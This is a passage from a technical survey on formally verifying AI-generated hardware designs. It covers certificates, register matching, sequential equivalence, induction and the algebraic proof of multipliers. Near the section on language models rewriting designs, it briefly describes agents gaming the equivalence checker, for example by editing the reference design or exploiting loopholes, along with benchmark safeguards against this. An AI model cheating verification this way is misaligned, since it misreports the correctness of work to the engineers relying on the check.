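These figures probably overstate how well the method would do on ambitious AI rewrites. Biere and colleagues made the optimised versions with one of ABC's own commands, which leaves much of the original structure in place. If an AI system replaces a whole algorithm, fewer internal points will match. Working with whole numbers instead of single bits can help here. *FORWORD*, a 2025 study of merging at this higher level, matched about half the points in pairs of encryption circuits, after which the proof was trivial.

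### Certificates for the solver's answer

A counterexample is easy to check by simulating it. "Unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect unless the solver also writes a certificate, which is a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the miter of f and g, six lines are enough:

1. a OR b
2. NOT a OR NOT b
3. NOT a OR c
4. c
5. NOT a
6. contradiction

To check a line, the program assumes that it is false and follows the consequences. If line 1 were false, a and b would both be 0. The gate clauses would then force f and g to 0, but the last clause of the formula requires them to differ, so line 1 must hold. Line 3 works the same way: if a were 1 and c were 0, line 2 would make b equal 0, and f and g would again both be 0. When the program reaches line 6, the earlier lines leave only a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, but this makes f and g both 1, which the last clause rules out, so no possibility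 remains.

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a widely used format in which each line also lists the clauses the checker should use, in order. The checker doesn't have to search for them, and is simple enough that researchers have proved such checkers correct by machine. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof can now take less time than finding it.

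A certificate lets engineers use a solver they have no reason to trust. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write hundreds of SAT solvers, each for one narrow family of problems, at an average cost of $37. On new equivalence problems from two open-source hardware projects, these solvers beat the projects' existing tools, which produced no proofs, even counting the time to check the new solvers' proofs. The proof checker rejected an answer from one of the AI-written solvers (for a different kind of problem), which occasionally dropped a minus sign when reading very long lines and so turned a negated variable into a plain one.

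SAT sweeping complicates certification because the checker alters the circuit between queries, so certificates for the individual answers don't show that it merged the right wires. Biere and colleagues avoid this by merging wires inside the solver, so that one certificate covers the whole miter. With certificates switched on, their solver proved 644 of the 665 optimised pairs, and a separate program confirmed 640 of the proofs. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) instead gives a machine-checked proof that the sweeping program preserves equivalence.

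The program that checks the certificates can also have faults. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found three checkers that accepted false proofs. One, drat-trim, read the number -010 as -8, because a leading zero marks base-eight numbers in some programming languages. Another accepted a final contradiction with no reasons given. Philipp's own checkers, which AI agents wrote and proved correct by machine, rejected all the false proofs.

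Philipp also describes a solver, Sundance, that produced a valid refutation of the wrong formula because it ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. The same can happen with circuits. The six lines above prove only that 31 clauses contradict each other, so the certificate will still pass if the program that translated the Verilog into clauses misread an operator or left out an output. A certificate therefore removes the need to trust the solver, but not the need to trust the translation.

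### Matching registers between RTL and netlist

Almost every real design has registers, so to use the combinational method, the checker pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist. It then treats the registers' outputs as extra inputs to the logic and their inputs as extra outputs. This splits a large design into separate comparisons, one for each output and one for each register's next value.

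If all the checks pass, the two designs agree on every clock cycle, by induction. Matched registers start with the same values. Whenever they hold the same values and the designs receive the same inputs, the designs produce the same outputs and the same next register values.

Combinational equivalence checking is routine after synthesis. The tool reads the RTL, makes its own simple gate-level version, matches the registers mainly by name, and compares the logic piece by piece. Jiang and Villa explain that engineers check every result instead of proving the synthesis software correct because a proof would require verifying all the tools involved, and "the process would be endless". *Robust Latch Mapping for Combinational Equivalence Checking*, a set of slides on industrial practice, describes repeated checks after synthesis and after late changes, on designs of a million gates and more.

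An AI system can rewrite the logic between the registers as freely as it likes without disturbing the matching. It could replace every slow adder with a fast one, for instance. Other common rewrites do break it:

- **A new encoding of states.** A controller with five states can store them in three registers as a binary number, or in five registers of which exactly one is 1. The registers then have no one-to-one pairing.
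- **An extra pipeline stage.** The new design has additional registers and delivers its results a cycle later.
- **Retiming.** The tool moves registers across gates, so they hold different values from the originals.

Merged or renamed registers are a smaller problem, because the synthesis tool can record what it changed. An AI agent could do the same, and nobody would have to trust its record, because a wrong match can make a correct design fail but cannot make a faulty one pass, as long as the checker confirms that matched registers start with equal values.

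An equivalence check can raise a false alarm even when the registers are matched correctly. For example, a four-bit counter might run from 0 to 9 and signal when it reaches 9 (1001 in binary). The original circuit tests all four bits. An AI-generated version might test only the first and last bits to save gates, which is correct because 9 is the only number in this range where both are 1. However, the checker treats the register values as free inputs, so it reports a difference at 11 (1011). The counter never reaches 11, but a check that covers only the logic between registers cannot establish that.

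## Proving equivalence when registers and timing have changed

Sequential equivalence checking works out which states a circuit can reach, which avoids false alarms like the one about the counter that runs from 0 to 9. It also handles rewrites that leave registers with no counterpart in the other design, such as a new state encoding or an extra pipeline stage. It is often needed for AI-written optimisations, because they save time and power by changing what the registers store.

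Clock gating, for example, switches off a register's clock when the register has nothing useful to store, because a register uses power at every clock tick even if its value stays the same. *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (Chang, Kim and Shin, 2026) describes a 32-bit register in a serial port that stored whatever was on a data bus at every tick. A language model changed it to store the bus value only when the bus's control signals marked the value as valid. Between valid writes, the old register can store meaningless values while the new one keeps its last valid value, so a checker that pairs the two registers will report a difference. The outputs still agree if the circuit never uses the register at those times, but proving this requires following the circuit over several cycles.

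### The product machine

To compare two designs over time, a checker runs them side by side on the same inputs. Together they form one larger circuit, the product machine. Its state (s, t) combines the contents s of the first design's registers with the contents t of the second's. An input x moves it to

(δ₁(s, x), δ₂(t, x))

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two designs' next-state functions. As in a miter, an output d is 1 when the designs' outputs differ. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from the start state. The designs are equivalent from that start state if d is 0 in every reachable state, for every input.

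Two designs can implement the same counter, which cycles continuously through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 1 in its last state. One design stores the count as a two-bit binary number. The other stores it in one-hot form, using four registers, h₀ to h₃, exactly one of which holds a 1. Each tick moves that 1 along by one place, and the output is h₃.

| Tick | Binary count | h₃h₂h₁h₀ | Output of both |
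|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 0010 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0100 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 1000 | 1 |

The product machine has six bits of storage and so 64 possible states, but it can reach only these four. The outputs agree in all four, so the counters are equivalent. A tool can easily list four states, but a design with a few hundred registers may have more reachable states than any tool could list, so tools often use induction instead.

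### Induction and invariants

A proof by induction shows that a property holds in the start state (the base case) and that whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in the next (the induction step). The induction step covers one clock cycle, so a SAT solver can check it like a combinational miter, with the register values as free inputs.

The obvious property, that the outputs agree, holds in the start state but fails the induction step. The solver can pick a count of 2 and the one-hot pattern 0001, where both outputs are 0. One tick later the count is 3 and the pattern is 0010, so the binary counter outputs 1 and the one-hot counter outputs 0. The product machine never reaches this pair of states, because 0001 occurs only with a count of 0, but the property does not rule the pair out. The outputs agree in 32 of the 64 states, and in 16 of those they disagree one tick later.

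One remedy is to prove a stronger property, such as that hᵢ is 1 exactly when the count is i. This is an invariant, meaning that it holds in every reachable state. It holds at the start, when the count is 0 and only h₀ is 1. Each tick moves the value of hᵢ into the next register and raises the count from i to i + 1 (or from 3 back to 0), so the invariant still holds afterwards. For i = 3, it means that the outputs agree. One-step induction therefore succeeds.

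The other remedy is k-step induction, in which the solver assumes that the property held for k ticks in a row and tries to prove it for the next tick. The base case must then cover the first k ticks. Three steps are too few for the counters, because if the count is 0 and all four one-hot bits are 0, the outputs agree for three ticks and differ on the fourth. Four steps are enough, because each design repeats its output every four ticks from any state, reachable or not, so outputs that agreed four ticks ago also agree now.

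This second proof breaks if both counters get an input that pauses them. The solver can then hold the bad pair (count 2, pattern 0001) for any number of ticks, with equal outputs, before letting the counters run until their outputs differ. Induction on the outputs alone therefore fails for every k. A tool can rule out these sequences by requiring all the states in a sequence to be different. With that requirement, k-step induction eventually proves any true property of a finite circuit, although k may have to be impractically large. The proof using the invariant doesn't need this requirement, because pausing leaves the invariant true.

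A result proved by four-step induction holds at every tick. The base case covers ticks 0 to 3, and the induction step extends this to tick 4, then tick 5, and so on. A bounded search of the first four ticks would establish only the base case.

*GateTruth* includes tasks in which agents improve an existing circuit, and checks the results with the Yosys command equiv_induct at a depth of 20 cycles. The paper describes the guarantee as holding within that depth. According to the Yosys documentation, however, the command proves that two designs will not diverge once they have agreed for that many cycles. The proof covers all later cycles but not the base case, so simulation or another check has to show that the designs agree at the start.

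### How tools find matching signals

The counters' invariant is easy to see for anyone who knows what the registers mean. A tool usually starts with a simpler kind of invariant, a set of equalities between internal signals, which it finds by extending SAT sweeping to circuits with memory:

1. Simulate the product machine from its start state and group the signals that always had the same value.
2. Assume that all these equalities hold at one tick, and ask the solver whether each still holds at the next.
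3. Drop the equalities that fail and test the rest again, since their proofs may have relied on the dropped ones.
4. When no more fail, merge the signals that remain equal.

Equalities between signals are not always enough to prove equivalence. The binary counter may have no wire that indicates a count of 2, so h₂ has nothing to match. In that case, the only matching pair is the two outputs, and one-step induction has already failed on them. The tool has to use induction over more steps, or an algorithm such as IC3 that constructs other kinds of invariant.

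Retiming often needs an arithmetic invariant. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TicTacBench*, give an example from a multiplier. The original circuit adds four partial sums and stores the total T. An agent based on GPT-5.4 changed it to store two smaller sums, P₀ and P₁, and add them after the registers, which leaves less work to do before the clock tick. No register in the new circuit holds the old total, but

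T = P₀ + P₁

always holds. All three registers start at 0. At each tick, T becomes a + b + c + d, while P₀ becomes a + b and P₁ becomes c + d. The equation also states that the outputs agree, so one-step induction on the outputs works, provided the checker has already matched the registers that supply a, b, c and d.

### Why the general problem is harder

Checking sequential equivalence is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Polynomial memory is enough because a search for a difference can guess the inputs one clock cycle at a time and store only the current state and the number of cycles so far. By Savitch's theorem, a search that doesn't rely on guessing also needs only polynomial memory. The problem is among the hardest of its kind because a circuit's registers can serve as the memory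 for any polynomial-memory computation. An engineer could build a circuit that runs the computation and outputs 1 if the answer is yes, then compare it with a circuit that always outputs 0.

A counterexample for a combinational circuit is a single set of inputs, but for a circuit with memory it can be a very long sequence of them. If a 64-bit counter misbehaves only at its highest value, the shortest counterexample has about 2^64 clock cycles, which would take 585 years to simulate at a billion cycles a second. An induction proof may avoid stepping through the whole sequence, but only if the tool finds the right invariant.

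### Reset and latency assumptions

The verdict also depends on how the designs start and how their outputs line up in time, and the user has to specify both.

The comparison usually starts from a common reset. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026), for example, requires identical outputs in every cycle after one reset cycle, for any inputs and any later resets. A rewrite may need new reset values to meet this requirement. If the multiplier's total started at 5 instead of 0, P₀ and P₁ would need start values that add up to 5. Some changes also alter the sequence of inputs that initialises a design. *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* (Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues) lists these among the changes that IBM's checker has to handle.

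Carl Pixley's theory of sequential hardware equivalence uses a stricter definition that makes no assumption about the values registers hold at power-up. Pixley calls two states equivalent if no input sequence makes the designs' outputs differ when the designs start in those states. An input sequence aligns a pair of states if it leads them to equivalent states. The designs are equivalent if every possible pair of start-up states can be aligned.

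If every pair of states has its own aligning sequence, a single sequence can align them all. It starts with a sequence that aligns the first pair. Those inputs move the second pair to some other pair of states, which also has an aligning sequence, and that sequence comes next. The first pair stays equivalent whatever inputs follow, so repeating this step for every remaining pair gives the full sequence.

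By this definition, the free-running binary counter is not equivalent even to a copy of itself. The two copies may power up with different counts, and because the counter has no inputs, nothing can align them. Adding a reset input fixes this, because one cycle of reset aligns the copies whatever their starting counts. The definition ignores any differences before alignment, so the user must make sure that nothing relies on the outputs until then.

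Pixley's patent, *Apparatus and method for determining sequential hardware equivalence*, uses binary decision diagrams to find such a reset sequence. At Intel, Kaiss, Goldenberg and colleagues refined the theory for a checker called Seqver, which synchronises the two designs automatically.

If the new design is allowed to be slower by a fixed n cycles, the product machine can delay the old design's outputs by n cycles and start comparing when the first delayed outputs arrive. Five of the 30 tasks in TicTacBench specify an extra delay of this kind, and its checker rejects any other delay. The proof covers only the block, so if the rest of the chip still reads the block's output at the old time, the chip will fail even though the block passed.

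A wrong assumption can make a check worthless. If a user sets the tool to assume that reset is always on, both counters stay at 0, and many faulty versions would pass the check too. Alvanaki and colleagues, whose method compares large numbers of AI-written designs, infer the clock and reset from port names such as "rst_n". This saves a lot of work, but a verdict may then depend on whether the AI named its ports in the usual way.

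### Language models that rewrite existing designs

Engineers were already using sequential checks on changes made by people. In *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence*, KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava report that on Intel's graphics designs, a 45-minute proof on one machine replaced a five-day run that the team had repeated every week using symbolic trajectory evaluation, another formal method. The team used such proofs for changes such as timing fixes and clock gating.

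Several research groups have since had language models make the changes. In *SymRTLO* (2025), which is typical, a model rewrites the code and writes tests to filter out the obvious failures, and a SAT-based equivalence checker then checks the remaining designs. The weakness of AI-written tests matters less here than in a benchmark, because a faulty design that passes them must still pass the equivalence check.

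*Dr. RTL* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns reusable optimisation strategies. On 20 designs, the system reduced the worst timing violation (how late the slowest signal arrives for its clock tick) by an average of 21 percent and area by 6 percent, compared with a commercial synthesis tool. Two later systems build on this work. *ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model reason for longer when its progress stalls. *Meta-RTL* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to improve the program that controls the search.

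| Source | Equivalence check | Designs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Siemens SLEC-Pro | 5 | Power 23.6% lower on average |
| Cuyckens and colleagues | 10,000 random inputs, then JasperGold | 3 | Area × power × delay 18–34% lower |
| Xiong and colleagues | JasperGold | 10 | Worst violations 20.5% smaller in total than Dr. RTL's, area 12.6% smaller |
| Wang and colleagues (TicTacBench) | SymbiYosys | 30 | Best agent met the timing target on 53.3% |

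The results are not directly comparable. Xiong and colleagues set a clock period of 0.1 nanoseconds, which none of their designs could meet, so the timing violations can rank the designs but do not show that any would work at a realistic speed. TicTacBench is more realistic because it measures timing after placing the gates and routing the wires. None of the eight models it tested solved 23 percent of its tasks. A year earlier, *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis* (2025) found that language models could optimise logic and arithmetic but did no better than compilers on complex timing control.

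The control unit of an encryption circuit, one of the designs that Meta-RTL improved, shows why these systems need a sequential check. The agent re-encoded the control unit's states as a two-bit group number and a two-bit index. This reduced the slowest path from eight levels of logic to five but increased the area by 14.2 percent. The agent later replaced four tests with one, because the four states that switch on the same output all had the same group number. The new version passed the equivalence check. Its area was 8.2 percent smaller than the original's, and its worst timing violation was 18.4 percent smaller.

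Chang and colleagues' clock-gating agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, saved more power than a commercial optimiser, which averaged 4.1 percent. Part of that gap may be due to the checker, because the team rejected some of the commercial tool's changes, for example to a decryption circuit, when they could not verify equivalence. The size of the savings also depends on workloads that the language model wrote, but the final designs used no more power than the originals under any of the three workloads tested.

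All the final designs from the clock-gating agents were equivalent to the originals because the procedure discards any that are not. *LongRTL* (2026) also reports 100 percent equivalence. The rates at which the checker refuted attempts or failed to decide them would be more useful, but the clock-gating, ARES and Meta-RTL papers do not give them.

Efe and colleagues use agents to turn anonymous netlists back into readable RTL, as an attacker might. Ordinary combinational checks are enough for most pieces of a netlist, but a rewrite that relies on one-hot encoding needs a sequential proof. The two final proofs of a run took a median of 2 seconds combined, and at most 251 seconds. The team rechecked 152 successful results with k-step induction and IC3, which confirmed 147 and ran out of time on five. All but one of the main test designs had fewer than 5,000 gates, so timeouts could well be more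 common on larger designs.

The biggest improvement in the ARES paper was checked by testing rather than by an equivalence proof. The team optimised a multiply-accumulate unit that a language model had drafted, and cut the product of its area, power and delay by an average of 72 percent. The outputs only had to be accurate to within 0.1 percent, so the team tested them on 100,000 random blocks of data for each number format. The unoptimised draft left plenty to improve, but the freedom to round differently may also have contributed to the reduction. *CODMAS* (2026) uses agents to add pipeline stages, which cut critical-path delay by about 25 percent, and likewise provides a testbench for each of its 120 examples.

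Rejecting every rewrite the checker cannot decide steers the agents towards changes it can prove. Chang and colleagues return the checker's error messages to an agent and allow ten attempts. Meta-RTL's second model adjusts the search partly so that more candidates pass. If the checker or its assumptions have a loophole, the same process will favour rewrites that exploit it.

The simplest way for an agent to cheat an equivalence check is to edit the reference design to match its rewrite. GateTruth disqualifies an agent that changes the reference design, the timing constraints or the formal properties. Meta-RTL runs its checker and scoring in a separate environment that neither of its models can change.

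## Arithmetic circuits and netlists optimised by machine learning

Formal proof suits AI output best when the circuit's function is fixed and easy to state, and the AI only looks for a smaller or faster way to compute it. A multiplier must output a × b however it is built, so its complete specification fits on one line. Nvidia and Google have used AI to search for such circuits and put the results into commercial chips.

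### PrefixRL's search for better adders

Fast adders usually work out their carries with a prefix circuit. Each bit position first computes g = ab, which is 1 if the position generates a carry by itself, and p = a XOR b, which is 1 if it passes on an incoming carry. The circuit then combines neighbouring blocks of positions. If H is the higher block and L the lower, the combined block has

g = g_H OR (p_H AND g_L), p = p_H AND p_L

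The combined block generates a carry if the higher block does, or if the lower block does and the higher one passes it on. This rule is associative, so the grouping does not affect the result. With four positions, a circuit can combine positions 0 and 1, then bring in 2, then 3, in three sequential steps. It can also combine 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 at the same time, then join the pairs, which takes two sequential steps but one more combining unit. A 32-bit adder has up to 2^465 possible arrangements.

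*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022), from Nvidia, uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to train an agent to search these arrangements. The agent starts from a textbook adder and adds or deletes one combining unit at a time. After each change, a repair step adds any intermediate blocks that are missing. A synthesis tool then builds the circuit for four target speeds, and the agent's reward is the reduction in area and delay. The 64-bit search took 500,000 changes and about five days on many machines.

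At equal delay, the learned adders were up to 16.0 percent smaller than the best earlier designs at 32 bits and up to 30.2 percent smaller at 64 bits. These largest savings came at demanding speed targets. Over much of the range, the 32-bit adders were only 2 to 8 percent smaller. In an industrial 8-nanometre process, the learned adders beat a commercial tool's adders at every speed target except the fastest. According to ALLPCB, an electronics website that appears to have reposted an Nvidia article, Nvidia's Hopper processors contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

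Roy and colleagues report no equivalence check. They rely on the repair step, which ensures that every block combines two adjacent blocks that together cover it exactly. Because the combining rule is associative, any such arrangement produces the right carries. This argument is sound, but it covers only the arrangement. A program still has to turn the arrangement into gates, and a synthesis tool then resizes and swaps those gates, so a bug in either could introduce an error. Formally verifying the finished netlist would catch such an error and take very little time. Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, verified a standard 256-bit adder in 15 milliseconds.

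### AlphaEvolve's rewrite of a TPU circuit

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The agent rewrote the Verilog of an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication to remove unnecessary bits. Google integrated the change into an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own AI chip.

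The announcement gives no figure for the area or power saved, and it doesn't name the "robust verification methods" that the proposal "must pass" to confirm that the circuit still works. Google's chip designers also validated the change. Synthesis tools later in the flow found the same improvement independently, so the rewrite may have saved little on the finished chip. This also suggests that the change was local, and an equivalence checker should handle a local change easily.

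A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that the agent had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company put it into silicon. The update does not report the size of the gain or how engineers verified the circuit. Google probably ran equivalence checks, since they are routine, but outsiders cannot confirm this. A proof matters more for a counterintuitive circuit because a human reviewer is less likely to spot a mistake in it.

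Other groups are building similar tools. *EvolVE* (2026), for example, applies evolutionary search with language models to writing and optimising Verilog in general.

### Why adders are easy to check and multipliers are not

Two adders can group their bit positions differently and still compute the same carry into each position, so SAT sweeping can merge the carries one by one.

Decision diagrams also work well for adders, and Müller and colleagues look for a limit on the number of steps needed to build the diagrams. Their framework counts the steps for adders of several widths and fits a polynomial to the counts. A language model then writes a program that tries to prove the limit with the theorem prover Z3. GPT-5 succeeded in nine of ten attempts for each of three adder types. With such a limit, an engineer knows that the check will finish in a predictable time. Müller and colleagues leave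 multipliers and prefix adders, the type that PrefixRL designs, to future work.

A 64-bit multiplier first multiplies each bit of a by each bit of b, which gives 4,096 partial products. It then adds these in 64 shifted rows, as in long multiplication. Suppose one circuit adds the first three rows as (R₁ + R₂) + R₃ and another as R₁ + (R₂ + R₃). The totals agree, but R₁ + R₂ and R₂ + R₃ are different numbers, so the wires that carry them do not match. With dozens of rows, two multipliers may have almost no equal signals between the partial products and the outputs. SAT sweeping then has little to merge, and the solver has to prove, bit by bit, that the order of addition doesn't matter. Decision diagrams also fail, whatever the variable order.

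Sweeping works again if both multipliers add their rows in the same way. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict the architecture of an optimised multiplier from the logic near its lowest and highest output bits. It then picks a template with that architecture, which an algebraic tool has already proved correct, and a SAT solver checks whether the multiplier is equivalent to the template. A wrong prediction wastes time but cannot make a faulty multiplier pass. The method was 4.9 times faster than leading algebraic tools. However, its templates cover at most 90 combinations of textbook parts, and an AI-invented multiplier may resemble none of them.

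### Proving a multiplier with algebra

The algebraic method treats each bit as the number 0 or 1 and each gate as an equation. "a AND b" becomes ab, and "NOT a" becomes 1 - a. A half adder, which adds two bits, has a sum bit s and a carry bit c:

s = a + b - 2ab, c = ab

Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first cancels the products:

2c + s = a + b

A multiplier is mostly half adders and full adders (which add three bits), so a tool can combine such equations from the outputs back to the inputs. A 2-bit multiplier has inputs a₁a₀ and b₁b₀ and outputs s₃s₂s₁s₀. It is correct if this expression is always 0:

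8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ - (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)

One half adder adds a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ to give s₁ and a carry k. Another adds a₁b₁ and k to give s₂ and s₃. The proof takes three substitutions:

1. Since 2s₃ + s₂ = a₁b₁ + k, the tool replaces 8s₃ + 4s₂ with 4a₁b₁ + 4k.
2. Since 2k + s₁ = a₁b₀ + a₀b₁, it replaces 4k + 2s₁ with 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁.
3. It replaces s₀ with a₀b₀.

The first part is now 4a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + a₀b₀, which is exactly the product in brackets, so the remainder is 0.

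Suppose an AI model wires a₀b₀ into the first half adder instead of a₁b₀. The remainder is then 2b₀(a₀ - a₁), and any input that makes it nonzero is a counterexample. With a = b = 1, the remainder is 2, and the circuit outputs 3 instead of 1. The tool replaces every square x² with x, which is valid because each variable is 0 or 1, and this leaves exactly one polynomial for each function of the inputs. The circuit is therefore correct if and only if the remainder is 0.

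The method handles whole-number addition and multiplication directly. Floating-point units also round their results, so engineers usually compare them with a software reference model instead.

### Which structures make the algebra blow up

The proof above is short because the half adders are already identified. A netlist may contain only individual gates. If the tool substitutes s long before c, the term -2ab stays in the expression and is multiplied by other terms before anything cancels it.

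Some of these terms are always 0, but the tool cannot detect this until it has substituted further. A half adder never outputs s = 1 and c = 1 together, so sc = 0. Substituting s = a + b - 2ab and c = ab turns sc into (a + b - 2ab)ab, which expands to ab + ab - 2ab and cancels. Until the tool makes these substitutions, every term that contains sc keeps growing. Tools therefore search for half adders first and delete such terms early. Synthesis makes half adders harder to find because it merges gates across adder boundaries and shares logic between adders.

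Long chains of OR gates can also produce very large polynomials. An OR of 20 signals expands into 2^20 - 1 terms, about a million. If the tool uses the inverted signals y = 1 - x, the same OR is 1 - y₁y₂...y₂₀, which has only two terms. The choice between a signal and its inverse can therefore determine whether a proof finishes.

*Spectral Approach to Verifying Non-linear Arithmetic Circuits* (2019) reports that the method could verify unoptimised 512-bit multipliers, but that its polynomials exploded in size on heavily optimised netlists. The gap between unoptimised and optimised circuits has since narrowed. Arisca, which runs several strategies in parallel, solved all 310 multipliers in a 64-bit benchmark with a limit of 10,000 seconds each. It solved 277 of them after one standard optimisation script and 222 after another. AMulet, an older tool, solved 243 of the original circuits, but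 23 and 7 of the optimised versions.

*Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) presents TalisMan2.0, a tool that samples the signals in part of the circuit, finds linear equations that fit the samples, and uses only those that a SAT solver proves. It also avoids large coefficients, which reach 2^127 for a 64-bit multiplier, by computing modulo several small primes. An expression that is 0 modulo each of these primes must be 0 if their product is larger than any value the expression can take.

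TalisMan2.0 solved all 207 of its benchmarks. The 192 unoptimised 64-bit multipliers took between 2 and 124 seconds each, and the slowest used a carry-lookahead adder for the final addition. Optimised 128-bit multipliers took about 34 seconds. However, all 15 optimised circuits came from the simplest architecture, which adds one row after another, so Arisca's 222 out of 310 is a better guide to difficult cases. Neither benchmark set includes multipliers designed by an AI search.

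The tools can verify more than plain multipliers. Arisca took 0.3 seconds to verify a unit that multiplies two 8-bit vectors of length 16 and sums the results, which is the basic operation of matrix multiplication.

The verifiers also have bugs. Li and colleagues found that RevSCA-2.0, an older tool, rejected some correct multipliers because its search for adders could change the circuit's logic. The same flaw could in principle hide a fault. Certificates would help, but Hofstadler and colleagues list them as future work.

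Engineers can make AI-generated RTL easier to prove correct by keeping its adders as separate modules. Li and colleagues note that VeSCMul, a method based on theorem proving, gives promising results but needs the adders to be separate. Once engineers have proved the RTL correct, they can use an ordinary equivalence check to compare it with the netlist.

### A processor learned from examples

In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), Cheng, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used statistics instead of proof. They generated the logic of a RISC-V processor in under five hours, using only examples of inputs and correct outputs. The manufactured chip ran at 300 MHz, booted Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

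The program builds a kind of decision diagram. At each point it samples inputs, and if the output is always 0 or always 1, it treats the output as constant there. Otherwise it splits the cases by another input bit. It also merges parts of the diagram that give the same output on every sample. The program builds these guesses into the processor without proving them, whereas SAT sweeping starts with the same kind of guess and then uses a solver to prove or refute it.

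Cheng and colleagues aim for an accuracy above 99.99999999999 percent, or thirteen nines. The figure comes from Intel's testing of the Pentium 4, which ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each, or 10^13 instructions. Their own theorem is much weaker at the sample sizes they used. It states that the probability of an error rate above δ is at most

T / (Kδ)

where T is the number of merging stages and K the number of samples. They took at most a million samples per node. Even with a single merging stage, δ = 10^-13 gives a limit of 10 million, which says nothing about a probability. For 99 percent confidence, a million samples support only an error rate below 1 in 10,000. A tighter analysis would still need about 3 × 10^13 samples without an error to support thirteen nines with 95 percent confidence.

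Even thirteen nines would not be enough. At a billion operations a second, an error rate of 10^-13 gives

10^9 × 10^-13 = 10^-4 errors per second

or one error every 2 hours and 47 minutes. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would have ten errors a second. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a single chip would make 100,000 errors a second.

These figures assume that real programs use inputs as random as the samples, which they do not. The 64-bit adder in the first section fails only when a carry travels from the lowest bit to the top. It is wrong on one random pair of inputs in 2^65, an accuracy of nineteen nines, but it fails whenever a program adds 1 to -1, because computers store -1 as a row of ones. The Pentium division bug of 1994 also affected only rare inputs.

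Cheng and colleagues say they could not use formal methods because these require a formal specification, and they had only examples. But they also compared their processor with a human-designed one whose internal registers behave identically. A combinational equivalence check needs matching registers, so the human-designed processor could have served as the reference for a proof.

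## Checking RTL against a C++ or SystemC reference model

A multiplier's specification fits on one line, but most arithmetic and signal-processing blocks need much longer ones. A floating-point unit has to round its results and handle infinities, and a video encoder follows a long published algorithm. Engineers usually write such a block first as a program in C, C++ or SystemC (a C++ library for describing hardware). The program is shorter than the RTL, simulates faster, and lets them try out an algorithm before anyone designs the circuit. They can then use it as the reference model to formally check the RTL.

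The check is most useful when the reference model and the RTL have different authors. *Automating Datapath Verification and Bug Correction via Equality Saturation* describes a standard industry practice in which one developer writes the reference from the specification without any contact with the RTL designer. If one of them misreads the specification, the same error is then unlikely to appear in both versions.

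### Lining up a program with a clock

A C function takes inputs and returns a result, and nothing in it indicates how many clock cycles the circuit may take. The user has to supply this number, the latency L. The tool then compares one transaction, meaning a single computation from inputs to result:

1. It turns the program into a formula by unrolling the loops, giving every assignment a new variable, and treating each "if" as a choice between two values.
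2. It copies the circuit's logic once per clock cycle and feeds the register values from each copy into the next.
3. It assumes that the program's inputs equal the circuit's inputs at cycle t.
4. It asks a solver whether the program's result can differ from the circuit's output at cycle t + L.

Suppose the reference is a C function that returns a × b for 16-bit a and b. The circuit computes the same product in three stages, each ending in registers:

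- Stage 1 stores the inputs as a₁ and b₁.
- Stage 2 multiplies a₁ by the low byte of b₁ and by the high byte of b₁, and stores the two products as P and Q.
- Stage 3 stores the output y = P + 256Q.

Inputs that arrive at cycle t reach y at cycle t + 3, so L is 3. If b_L and b_H are the low and high bytes of b, then

y(t+3) = P(t+2) + 256Q(t+2)
= a(t)b_L(t) + 256a(t)b_H(t)
= a(t)b(t)

The equation no longer contains the registers' earlier contents, so the proof holds for every t and from any starting state without an invariant, even though the circuit begins a new multiplication at every tick. A circuit that carries a value over between transactions, such as a running total, would need an invariant.

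Now suppose AI-generated RTL reads the high byte in stage 2 directly from the input b instead of from b₁. By then the next pair of numbers has arrived, so the circuit computes a(t)b_L(t) + 256a(t)b_H(t+1). The solver can find a counterexample with a = 1 and b = 0, followed one cycle later by b = 256, where the circuit outputs 256 instead of 0. A testbench that holds each pair of inputs steady until the result appears would miss the fault, as would a formal check that assumes steady inputs.

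Some circuits take a varying number of cycles to produce a result. *Verifying Non-friendly Formal Verification Designs* (Olmos, Gerl and colleagues at the chipmaker Infineon, 2024) describes a method that lets the user add a condition, so that the tool compares results only in the cycles that meet it. *CREST* (Tiemeyer, Melham and colleagues, 2019) reports that a commercial tool proved a floating-point adder equivalent to a C model without human help. The adder saves area by shifting one bit per cycle and can take 108 cycles for one addition.

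### The same line in two languages

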